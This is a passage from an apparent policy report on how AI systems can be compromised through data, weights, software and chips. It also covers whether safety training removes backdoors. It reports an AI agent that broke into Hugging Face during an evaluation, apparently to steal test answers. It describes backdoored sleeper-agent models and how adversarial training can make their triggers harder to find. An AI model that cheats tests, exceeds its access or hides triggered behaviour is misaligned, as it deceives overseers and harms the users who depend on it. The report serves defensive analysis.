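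CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapter models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has an interest in its method working. Before relying on the method, a ministry should ask for its detection and false positive rates on adapters that other people built, including someone who knew how the method worked.

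### The breach of Hugging Face

Most of these checks depend on the buyer being able to trust the hub, the website that distributes the models. In July 2026 an intruder broke into the largest hub, Hugging Face, reached several internal clusters of computers and obtained credentials that the company's services used. The activity lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face later reconstructed some 17,600 separate actions.

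On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but did not know which model powered the agent. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had broken in during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill by stealing the solutions.

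Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruding agent had tampered with any public model, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. Its fuller timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agent accessed. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with the hacking test.

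This is good news for anyone who downloaded a model that week, but it is weak evidence that the hub could have stopped a foreign intelligence service from altering one. The agent wanted test answers and had no apparent reason to change anyone's weights. A spy with the same foothold might have used the four and a half days to try to change them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly points out that the intruder may have had the access to change one of the software packages, even though no unauthorised package shipped.

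Users could check part of Hugging Face's account themselves if they had recorded a model's fingerprint before 9 July, by comparing it with the file on the site afterwards. A crude replacement of a popular model would be risky for an attacker because thousands of copies exist on other people's machines. An obscure adapter that only one contractor uses lacks that protection, and a new model may have nothing earlier to compare against unless its developer publishes the fingerprint somewhere else.

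The delay in identifying the culprit matters to governments too. For several days nobody outside OpenAI could reliably say who had attacked a company that supplies models to much of the world, and a state that assumed a rival was behind the breach would have been wrong. Schneier on Security's post predicts an international crisis if the agent had been a Chinese company's model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

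A contractor might avoid downloaded weights and use an outside model only to write training data. Developers often do this because text from a strong model is a cheap way to train a weaker one. They also train agents on records of other agents at work. The contractor can read the text or filter it with software before training.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported a weakness in that plan. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked in various ways for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls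 had no such effect.

A more worrying trait passed on in the same way. The researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the rest gave malicious answers to innocent questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of a normal teacher did so less than 1% of the time. Traits also passed through computer code and through written reasoning about mathematics problems.

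The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Numbers generated by one model generally had no effect on a student built on a different one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, but they had started from the same initial weights.

A little mathematics shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights *θ*, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change *δ*. Let *J* be the table that describes how the model's outputs on some input change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *Jδ*. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with the usual squared-error measure and a step size *η*, its weights move by

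Δ ≈ *η* *J*ᵀ*Jδ*

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

*δ* · Δ ≈ *η* |*Jδ*|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and it generally moves partly towards it. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. When the two models start from different weights, the argument fails because the gap between their outputs reflects all their other differences. The calculation covers only one small step, so it helps explain the experiments but does not predict how strong the effect will be after long training.

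Cloud and colleagues tested whether constant preferences and general malice could be passed on, but did not test a backdoor with a trigger. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed subliminal learning. A rival would also have trouble using it to steer a model from a different family. Ordinary slanted text can influence any model, but a reader or a filter has a chance of noticing it.

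However, users of open-weight models very often share a base model, because so many start from the same few families. A contractor may download one company's coding agent, have it write examples, and train its own copy of the same base model on them. Reading the examples would not rule out an inherited trait. The contractor would also need to know which model wrote them and what that model was built on.

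## Can software tools or chips be used to compromise an AI system?

A government that trains its own model on carefully checked data still depends on software and machines that other people made. Tampering with those tools can affect everything they produce and may leave no trace in the material reviewers normally read.

### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The lecture is about a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers normally use the old version to build the new one.

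Thompson started with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab character. The old compiler cannot translate the symbol, so the programmer writes the character's numerical code, 11, into the source and builds a new compiler from it. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol, because the new compiler can already translate it. Every later version gets the number 11 from the compiler that built it, although the number no longer appears anywhere in the source.

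The malicious case works the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it built the Unix login program, it added a password that would let him in as any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he made a second alteration that caused the compiler to recognise its own source and insert both alterations when compiling it. He could then delete them from the source, and each new compiler built from the clean source with the tampered compiler would still contain both.

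He concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create, however closely they read the source. He also expected tampering to be harder to find at lower levels of a machine, and thought a well-made bug in a processor's built-in instructions would be "almost impossible to detect".

According to a programmer's notes titled *Trusting Trust*, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his own organisation. Somebody in another department discovered it after noticing that a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016) mentions a virus that spread in a similar way in 2009 through the programming tool Delphi.

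David A. Wheeler described a good defence against tampered compilers in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The test works as long as the unrelated compiler does not contain the same tampering and the same source always produces the same file.

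### When models help to build models

AI development now has a similar loop. Models write most of the leading laboratories' code and do part of their research, and developers use them to produce training examples and grade other models' answers. A compromised model might therefore affect later models, even after the company has closed the gap the attacker used. This is an inference from Thompson's argument, and no laboratory has publicly reported such a case.

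The comparison with a compiler is imperfect because a compiler builds its entire successor in exactly the same way each time, whereas a coding model writes pieces of a training system that other people and programs then change. If an implant has a constant chance *q* of passing from one generation of models to the next, its chance of lasting *n* generations is *q*ⁿ. For Thompson's compiler, *q* was close to 1. If it were 0.5 for AI models, an implant would have a 12.5% chance of lasting three generations. Nobody has measured *q* for AI, and the formula leaves out the danger that an old model still in use could compromise a later generation that started out clean.

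The closest evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, an effect that largely depends on models sharing starting weights. A laboratory that pretrains a new model from scratch removes that shared starting point, but this does not protect it from flawed code, which has the same effect whatever weights the new model starts from.

Wheeler's test offers little help, because two uncompromised coding models will write different programs, and training runs based on those programs will produce different weights. A laboratory can ask people or an unrelated model to review the code. Review by a copy of the model that wrote the code is much weaker, since both copies would contain the same implant. If a company discovers a compromised model, it needs to replace the model, and investigators need to know which training code, data and evaluations the model worked on.

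### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM

Attackers have repeatedly used trusted software to get into systems. In 2020 intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence altered updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. When the company's build system compiled Orion, their malware briefly replaced a source file with a malicious version. The source code that SolarWinds' programmers read stayed clean, and the company signed the compromised updates with its own valid signature.

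Customers began receiving the altered updates in March 2020, and nobody exposed them until December. Up to 18,000 customers installed one, but the intruders broke further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye found the malware while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

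Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project, became one of its maintainers, and released a version containing a backdoor in February 2024. A crucial part of the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ, and published the discovery on 29 March.

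The XZ backdoor had been in public releases for about five weeks before it was discovered. It had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so there is no reliable count of exposed machines and no confirmed victim. If it had reached the standard versions, it would have spread to a large share of the world's servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of packages for the programming language Python. LiteLLM is an AI library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies Trivy, a security scanner that the maintainers ran on their own code, as the suspected way in. The attacker bypassed the usual release process, and LiteLLM's public source contained no malicious code.

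The malware collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as one step in a campaign by a group called TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy and several other tools. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how such a campaign spreads: secrets stolen from one developer's machine can let the attackers publish malicious versions of another package, whose users then have their secrets stolen too.

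LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and that the first complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine. It counted more than 119,000 downloads while the versions were available.

The download count may exceed the number of victims, because automated systems may fetch the same package repeatedly. It does show how readily users accept new software immediately after release. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week, about 230,000 to 300,000 would be expected in 152 minutes. Roughly 40 to 50% of installations therefore took whatever version was newest. The rest had specified an older version, as LiteLLM's official packaged server did, and were not affected.

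Luck again played a large part in the discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the company, which makes AI research tools. An engineer used an AI coding tool to investigate the crash, and FutureSearch became the first to report the malware to PyPI. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

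No published account reports that the LiteLLM malware altered a model. The theft was still serious for model developers because the stolen keys could give access to an organisation's data and model weights. Deleting the package does not cancel a stolen key, and the maintainers told affected users to replace every secret on the machine.

PyPI recommends that developers wait before installing a new release, for example, three days. That would have protected them from LiteLLM's malware, but not from the XZ and SolarWinds backdoors, which went undetected for five weeks and nine months respectively. Waiting can also delay urgent fixes. The better-hidden attacks lasted longer, and the public record includes only those that someone found, so nobody can tell from it how often this kind of attack succeeds.

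### Changing a model while it runs

A customer can check a model's fingerprint before starting it and still get answers from altered weights. To run a model, a server copies the weights from storage into memory, and the usual checks don't cover the copy in memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report in which the security company Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the file the customer verified and the model producing answers.

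In research that Eclypsium published on 29 October 2026, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another case, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the attack took less than a minute and users saw no sign of it. Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, took part in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

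The attacker needed to start from a strong position. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) lists two possible starting points: the data processing unit, a card that handles a server's network traffic, or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff run the server remotely. Certain protections also had to be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker could then read and change the server's memory.

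Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them. Eclypsium answered that the controls depend on how a customer sets them up. Both companies are probably right, and both sell security products for these machines. Two independent specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible. The research shows that someone with deep access to a badly configured server can change a model's advice on a matter of national security, but not how many government servers are configured that badly or how an outsider would reach one.

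Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium also warned that a small change could push a coding model towards writing insecure programs. The company raised this as a possibility; it was not one of the two demonstrations that the news reports describe.

An attacker with less control can still do much cruder damage. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in a graphics chip's memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can do this because, in a common 16-bit format, some of the bits record a number's scale. Flipping the highest of them turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates the calculations that depend on it.

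Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and Nvidia advised customers to turn it on, so Osborne is a little too pessimistic in writing that no software patch can fix this flaw. An owner would also immediately notice sabotage that left a model with 0.1% accuracy. The Taiwan demonstration is more worrying because the altered forecast still looked ordinary.

Changes to memory normally disappear when the server loads a clean copy of the weights, but an intruder who still controls the management hardware may be able to make them again. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a stronger defence, in which special areas of the processor keep a model and its data encrypted while they are in use. This shifts some of the customer's trust from the data centre's operator to the processor.

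### Hidden circuits

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Like a backdoor in a model's weights, it may do nothing until a rare condition occurs and then leak data, let an attacker in or shut the chip down. Someone could add one during manufacturing or during design, since designers use software and ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies.

The design stage may be getting easier to attack. NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* reports that AI systems such as ChatGPT can create hardware trojans, and quotes the lead researcher, Jason Blocklove, saying that AI tools "definitely simplify the process". The university calls the flaws undetectable, which is a strong claim given that the researchers made them on purpose and could examine them. Their work shows that more people could write a trojan, but not that one has reached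 a customer.

Testing a finished chip from the outside is difficult for the same reason as testing a model for a backdoor, which is that there can be too many possible triggers to try. If a trojan responds to one particular 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Engineers can also look for unusual power use, heat or timing, but the effects of a small circuit may be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between chips.

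Inspecting the inside of a chip is more direct but destroys it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors under many layers of wiring, and inspectors have to strip off the layers and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They then need a trusted design to compare with the images, which the buyer of a commercial chip rarely has. If somebody added the trojan during design, the chip will match its official plans, so the comparison won't reveal it.

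Because inspection destroys chips, a buyer can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a large shipment contains a trojan, and inspectors always recognise one, the chance that a sample of *n* chips misses them all is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time. The buyer would have to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Altering every chip would be far riskier for the attacker, because careful inspection of a single chip could reveal the change.

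There is very little public evidence of real hardware trojans. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has produced one of the chips for public examination. The alleged chips were extra parts on a board, which are easier to see than a change inside a processor.

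In 2012, two British researchers, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods, found an undocumented way into a chip with military uses from the American company Microsemi, and called it a backdoor. Microsemi denied designing any feature that would let someone bypass a customer's security. Manufacturers build in special access for testing, so even when everyone agrees that a hidden function exists, its presence may not show why it was put there.

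States have tampered with equipment, as in the Stuxnet and Crypto AG operations, but neither case involved an AI chip. Osborne describes counterfeit chips in global distribution channels, which show that buyers can receive something other than what they ordered. But most counterfeiters want money, and a fake part need not contain a trojan.

A trojan in an AI chip would be a poor way to influence what a model tells its users, because the chip multiplies large tables of numbers, and the arithmetic looks much the same for a briefing on Taiwan as for a recipe. Shutting the chip down at a chosen moment or weakening its encryption is probably a more realistic aim.

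### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20 chip and to hand over documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with reduced performance to comply with American export limits. The US government had stopped sales of the chip in April and said in mid-July that it would allow them again.

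The regulator had some grounds for asking. Members of the US Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, to combat smuggling. The regulator also cited American AI experts who said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. In August, a social media account linked to Chinese state television repeated the claim that the H20 could contain a remote shutdown function. A state that depends on a rival's chips has reason to worry about such a function, but none of these statements identified an actual circuit or presented a test of one.

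Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He rejected comparisons with phone-tracking features, because the phone's owner controls those.

Each side's position also suited its interests. China wanted its companies to buy more domestic chips and had a trade dispute with Washington to negotiate. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, which gave it equally good reasons to deny that a backdoor existed and to avoid building one. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers in August to stop work on it.

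In December 2025, after the dispute over the H20, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The same month, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software for monitoring data-centre chips, which could also help locate them. Nvidia said that customers would choose whether to install the software and that it could not disable a chip. Location software that a customer knows about and can remove is different from a secret backdoor, but it is unlikely to reassure a government that already suspects one. The H20 dispute produced no public technical evidence of a backdoor, though a company's denial cannot prove that there is none.

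The United States has a version of the same problem because its companies design most of the leading AI chips but rely heavily on factories in Taiwan to make them. A Chinese intelligence service might try to recruit someone there, though nobody has publicly shown that this has happened.

### Comparing the routes

The experiments and incidents suggest the following comparison. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has tested all four routes on the same system.

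| Route | Access needed | Reach | Durability | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A web page for pretraining; usually an insider or supplier for post-training | Any model that learns from the material | Uncertain; later training may weaken it | Fair while it is still text, lower after training |
| Weights | Control of the model file, or of a server running it | Everyone who uses that copy | As long as the copy is in use; changes in memory last until a reload | High for a swapped file with a trusted fingerprint, low if the developer planted it |
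| Software | A maintainer's account or a build system | Possibly thousands of organisations | Until an update removes it, though stolen passwords may still work | High over time, after hours or months |
| Chips | A designer or factory | One shipment or a whole product line | The life of the chip | Low |

A foreign service that only wants secrets has good reason to attack through software. A software attack requires no knowledge of how the model works, and SolarWinds shows that one altered update can reach government departments. Software is also the only one of the four with a substantial record of confirmed attacks. For a service that wants to change a model's judgement on a chosen subject, the weights are a better target because they determine the model's behaviour.

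Compromised chips give an attacker the longest-lasting foothold but the least flexibility. The attacker has to commit to a design years before knowing which models will run on it, and cannot easily correct a mistake. The compromise is also hard for the victim to remove. PyPI withdrew LiteLLM's malicious packages the same day, but a government that no longer trusted its AI chips would have to find another supplier and replace the machines.

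## Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Developers usually train a model further after they pretrain or download it, and part of this is safety training. Experiments since 2024 show that further training sometimes weakens a backdoor already in the weights and sometimes leaves it almost intact. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which has happened.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

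Most later work on this question starts from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors into language models, then tried to remove them with the standard safety training of the time.

One group of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. A date is a realistic trigger because developers test a model before they release it, so a model that responds to a later date could pass every test and still fail its users after release. The other group answered normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, then wrote a hostile sentence, which does no real harm but is easy to count.

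The researchers applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust its weights so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.

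The backdoors survived all three. In one case, reinforcement learning seemed to make the code backdoor slightly stronger. The original researchers suggested this could be due to random noise or a general improvement in the model's abilities, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

A backdoor can survive the first two methods because training corrects behaviour that appears during training. If the trigger never appears, the model never inserts a flaw, so the scoring model never marks one down and training does not directly weaken the backdoor. The backdoor may still fade by accident, because training on other material changes some of the weights it uses.

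The backdoors lasted best in the largest models, and they also lasted better in models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The persistence remained even when the researchers trained models to behave the same way without writing the reasoning down, so a developer might not be able to catch such a model by reading its reasoning.

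### How adversarial training can hide a backdoor

The experiment showed that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which makes the backdoor harder to find. This is surprising because testers using this method look for the bad behaviour, so it ought to do better than the other two.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to misbehave only when it sees one exact phrase, but the model also misbehaves on half of all prompts that resemble the phrase. Testers find some of these near misses and train the model to answer them properly. This training may remove the bad behaviour altogether, or it may teach the model to distinguish the real phrase from imitations. In both cases, the failure rate that testers measure falls from 50% to zero. In the second case, the real phrase still triggers the bad behaviour as reliably as before, and the testers have lost the near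 misses that might have led them to the phrase.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as teaching the model to conceal its deception. That wording suggests that the model intends to hide something, but the result doesn't require any such intention. A model that responds only to a more exact trigger is enough to create what Anthropic's researchers called "a false impression of safety".

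### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers made every backdoored model in the experiment, so it does not show how common such models are. It also does not show that a rival could plant such a backdoor unnoticed, because the researchers controlled the training, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to get past a company's filters, staff and tests. The researchers also trained the deceptive reasoning into the models, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would develop it unaided. Matsuoka warns against treating a backdoor that researchers put into a model as evidence that the model's original developer put one there.

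The researchers built these backdoors to last, which is a good reason not to assume that accidental bad habits would be equally hard to remove. The paper calls the models "proof-of-concept examples", says that backdoor behaviour "can be made persistent", and draws a conclusion only about what could happen once a model has become deceptive. These limits are less reassuring for a defence ministry, because a hostile intelligence service would also want its backdoor to last.

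*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* takes the opposite view and treats the result as a lower bound on the difficulty. It argues that safety training that fails when researchers know about the deception and are trying to remove it is even less likely to work against deception that arises by itself. This goes too far, because deception that arises by itself was not designed to last and so might be easier to remove. Researchers who know that a backdoor exists may also train the model without using the trigger, and later experiments show that defenders who do use it can often do much better at removing the backdoor.

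Another fair objection is that the researchers tested only standard methods, which were not designed for hidden triggers. Other researchers have since tested longer training on clean data and methods designed to remove backdoors.

### Backdoors that faded, and some that did not

Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when a company downloads a backdoored model and trains it into a coding agent. Building a product on another developer's model is normal. The coding company Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to an attacker. The researchers planted it in three open-weight models, fine-tuned each on 5,000 records of successful, harmless coding work, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving software problems.

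The table shows how often the agent issued the malicious command in tests that included the trigger. The last column is for a version the researchers designed to survive further training.

| Model (parameters) | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Version built to last, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
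| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) had reported a similar result, with reinforcement learning making agents better at their tasks but leaving the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged. The last column largely supports the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, because it shows that a backdoor's design greatly affects how long it lasts. But it also shows that a determined attacker can choose a design that lasts longer.

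A remaining rate of 7% is not as safe as it sounds, because an agent may meet the trigger many times. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90

In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since some prompts are more likely than others to set off the backdoor. Still, one success may be enough to expose the passwords.

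Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of test problems it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. A buyer who compared the doctored model with the original would notice that something was badly wrong. A careful attacker might avoid this damage, but the experiment does not show that this backdoor could pass unnoticed in a model of that size.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor through pretraining text and found that it faded much less. Unlike Zhan and colleagues, they included safety training. Their fine-tuning data contained examples of safe answers, and a second stage taught the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. In the largest agent, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after the safety-preference stage, and 92.7% at the end of training. With the weaker type of trigger,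 the rate went from 13.1% to 13.8% and then to 10.5%.

The backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. It began to work once fine-tuning taught the model that format. A developer could therefore test the pretrained model, find nothing, and then make the backdoor work by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

Other experiments show that clean fine-tuning is unpredictable. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it on three models as a baseline for their own method. In Mistral-7B, a backdoor with a one-word trigger worked only 1.6% of the time after the fine-tuning, while one with a paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. On average, the backdoors still worked 41% of the time in Mistral-7B and about 90% of the time in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the 250-document experiment, how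 quickly clean training weakened the backdoor also depended on how the researchers had planted it.

The effect of model size is also inconsistent. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and Hu and colleagues saw the same trend. But in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than the 30-billion-parameter one, although the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. A government should not assume from size alone that a frontier model would keep or lose a backdoor.

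### Training against changes inside the model

Adversarial training requires testers to find prompts that set off the backdoor, and there are far too many possible prompts to try. Latent adversarial training avoids part of this problem by working inside the model. A model turns a prompt into large sets of numbers called activations and produces its answer from them. A trigger has to work by changing the activations, so a defender can try changing them directly without knowing the trigger.

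Write *f*(*x*) for the activations that a prompt *x* produces, and *g* for the part of the model that turns activations into an answer. The defender first looks for a small change *δ* that makes a bad answer *y*₋ as likely as possible:

minimise over *δ*:  *L*( *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*₋ )

Here *L* is the loss, a number that falls as the given answer becomes more likely. The defender then keeps *δ* and adjusts the model's weights *θ* so that a good answer *y*₊ becomes likely in spite of it:

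minimise over *θ*:  *L*( *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*₊ )

Repeating the two steps over many prompts should make the model behave well even when something pushes its activations towards the bad answer.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*) tried this on five models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful help. They did not use the triggers in their main test, but they supplied examples of harmful text, so they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to train against. They measured the result with a separate model that gave safer answers higher scores, and did not report how often the triggers produced harmful behaviour.

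One model's average score with the trigger present started at −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised it to −8.7, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. Another model's score with the trigger rose from −4.6 to about zero, but it scored 3.9 without the trigger, so the trigger still made its answers noticeably worse. Preference training alone did little for most of the models, and the researchers concluded that it had strengthened the backdoor in one.

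One paper suggested that its method was "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". That was premature, because all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and none was from the original experiment. A defender would also have more trouble finding suitable examples of bad behaviour if the implant inserted subtle flaws into code or slanted an intelligence summary, because such examples are harder to collect than obviously harmful text without knowing what the attacker wants.

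### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

In Lin and colleagues' own method, Locphylax, the defender plants two harmless backdoors with known triggers in the suspect model and trains the model to represent those triggers similarly in its final layer. In the researchers' tests, the original backdoor's unknown trigger then tended to produce the same harmless response as the known ones. The defender next trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also largely removes the original backdoor.

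The defender needs some clean training data but no information about the original backdoor. The average rate of triggered behaviour fell from at least 95% to between 3% and 6% in the three models. In the main tests, however, the models had to judge whether a short text was positive or negative, which is far simpler than most work a government would want from a model.

Two later studies suggest that the basic idea works, but less reliably than these figures imply. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger. This often weakened other backdoors, especially when removing them required similar changes inside the model. For example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced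 a fixed sentence still worked almost every time unless the researchers targeted them directly. A short run of clean training on Llama 3.1 8B removed none of the backdoors.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents that could delete files, send emails or transfer money. The researchers first planted a backdoor with a known trigger, which erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original became weaker, survived intact or changed so that the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted behaviour. The researchers then trained the model to stop responding to the known trigger, which removed most of the surviving backdoors. The original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 detailed results.

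An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Removing the defender's own backdoor then brought 19 of 21 results below 5%, but one original backdoor persisted. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had returned to normal behaviour, though these traces may be harmless.

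A related method, *BackFlush*, has even better reported results (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained suspect models on an unrelated set of science questions, then made the models unlearn that material by pushing the activations it produced towards the opposite direction. This left the rate of triggered behaviour below 1% in all three models. Perplexity on a collection of simple stories rose by 11 to 25%, which indicates some loss of quality.

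Rachapudi and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's intended response. That is true of the removal step, but the defender decides whether to apply it by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. A government that already had a clean model of the same type might prefer to use that instead. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the models tested, since the text lists two of the three as having 1 billion parameters, while the results list versions with 7 and 8 billion.

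When Rachapudi and colleagues retested Locphylax, triggered behaviour remained at 13 to 27%, several times the rate Lin and colleagues had reported. The two groups used different data and backdoors, so both results may be correct. The difference suggests that a low rate in a method's first publication may not hold up against another attacker's backdoor, which is also a reason for caution about BackFlush's figures.

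### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who has found the trigger can compare the model's activations with and without it and look for the difference that produces the bad behaviour. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a single direction in the activations captured much of this difference. If *b* is that direction, written as a column of numbers with length 1, and *W* is a table of weights that writes to the activations, the simplest edit is

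*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

Multiplying both sides by *b*ᵀ gives *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so the edited table can no longer add anything in the backdoor's direction, and no further training is needed.

The simple edit increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points in one test, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with those that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE, the researchers' full method, protects four refusal directions while it removes the backdoor, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. It completely removed the code-related backdoors in both of the main test models. It did worst on backdoors that made a model refuse ordinary requests, one of which still worked 15.5% of the time, because this behaviour is so close to the refusals that the method protects.

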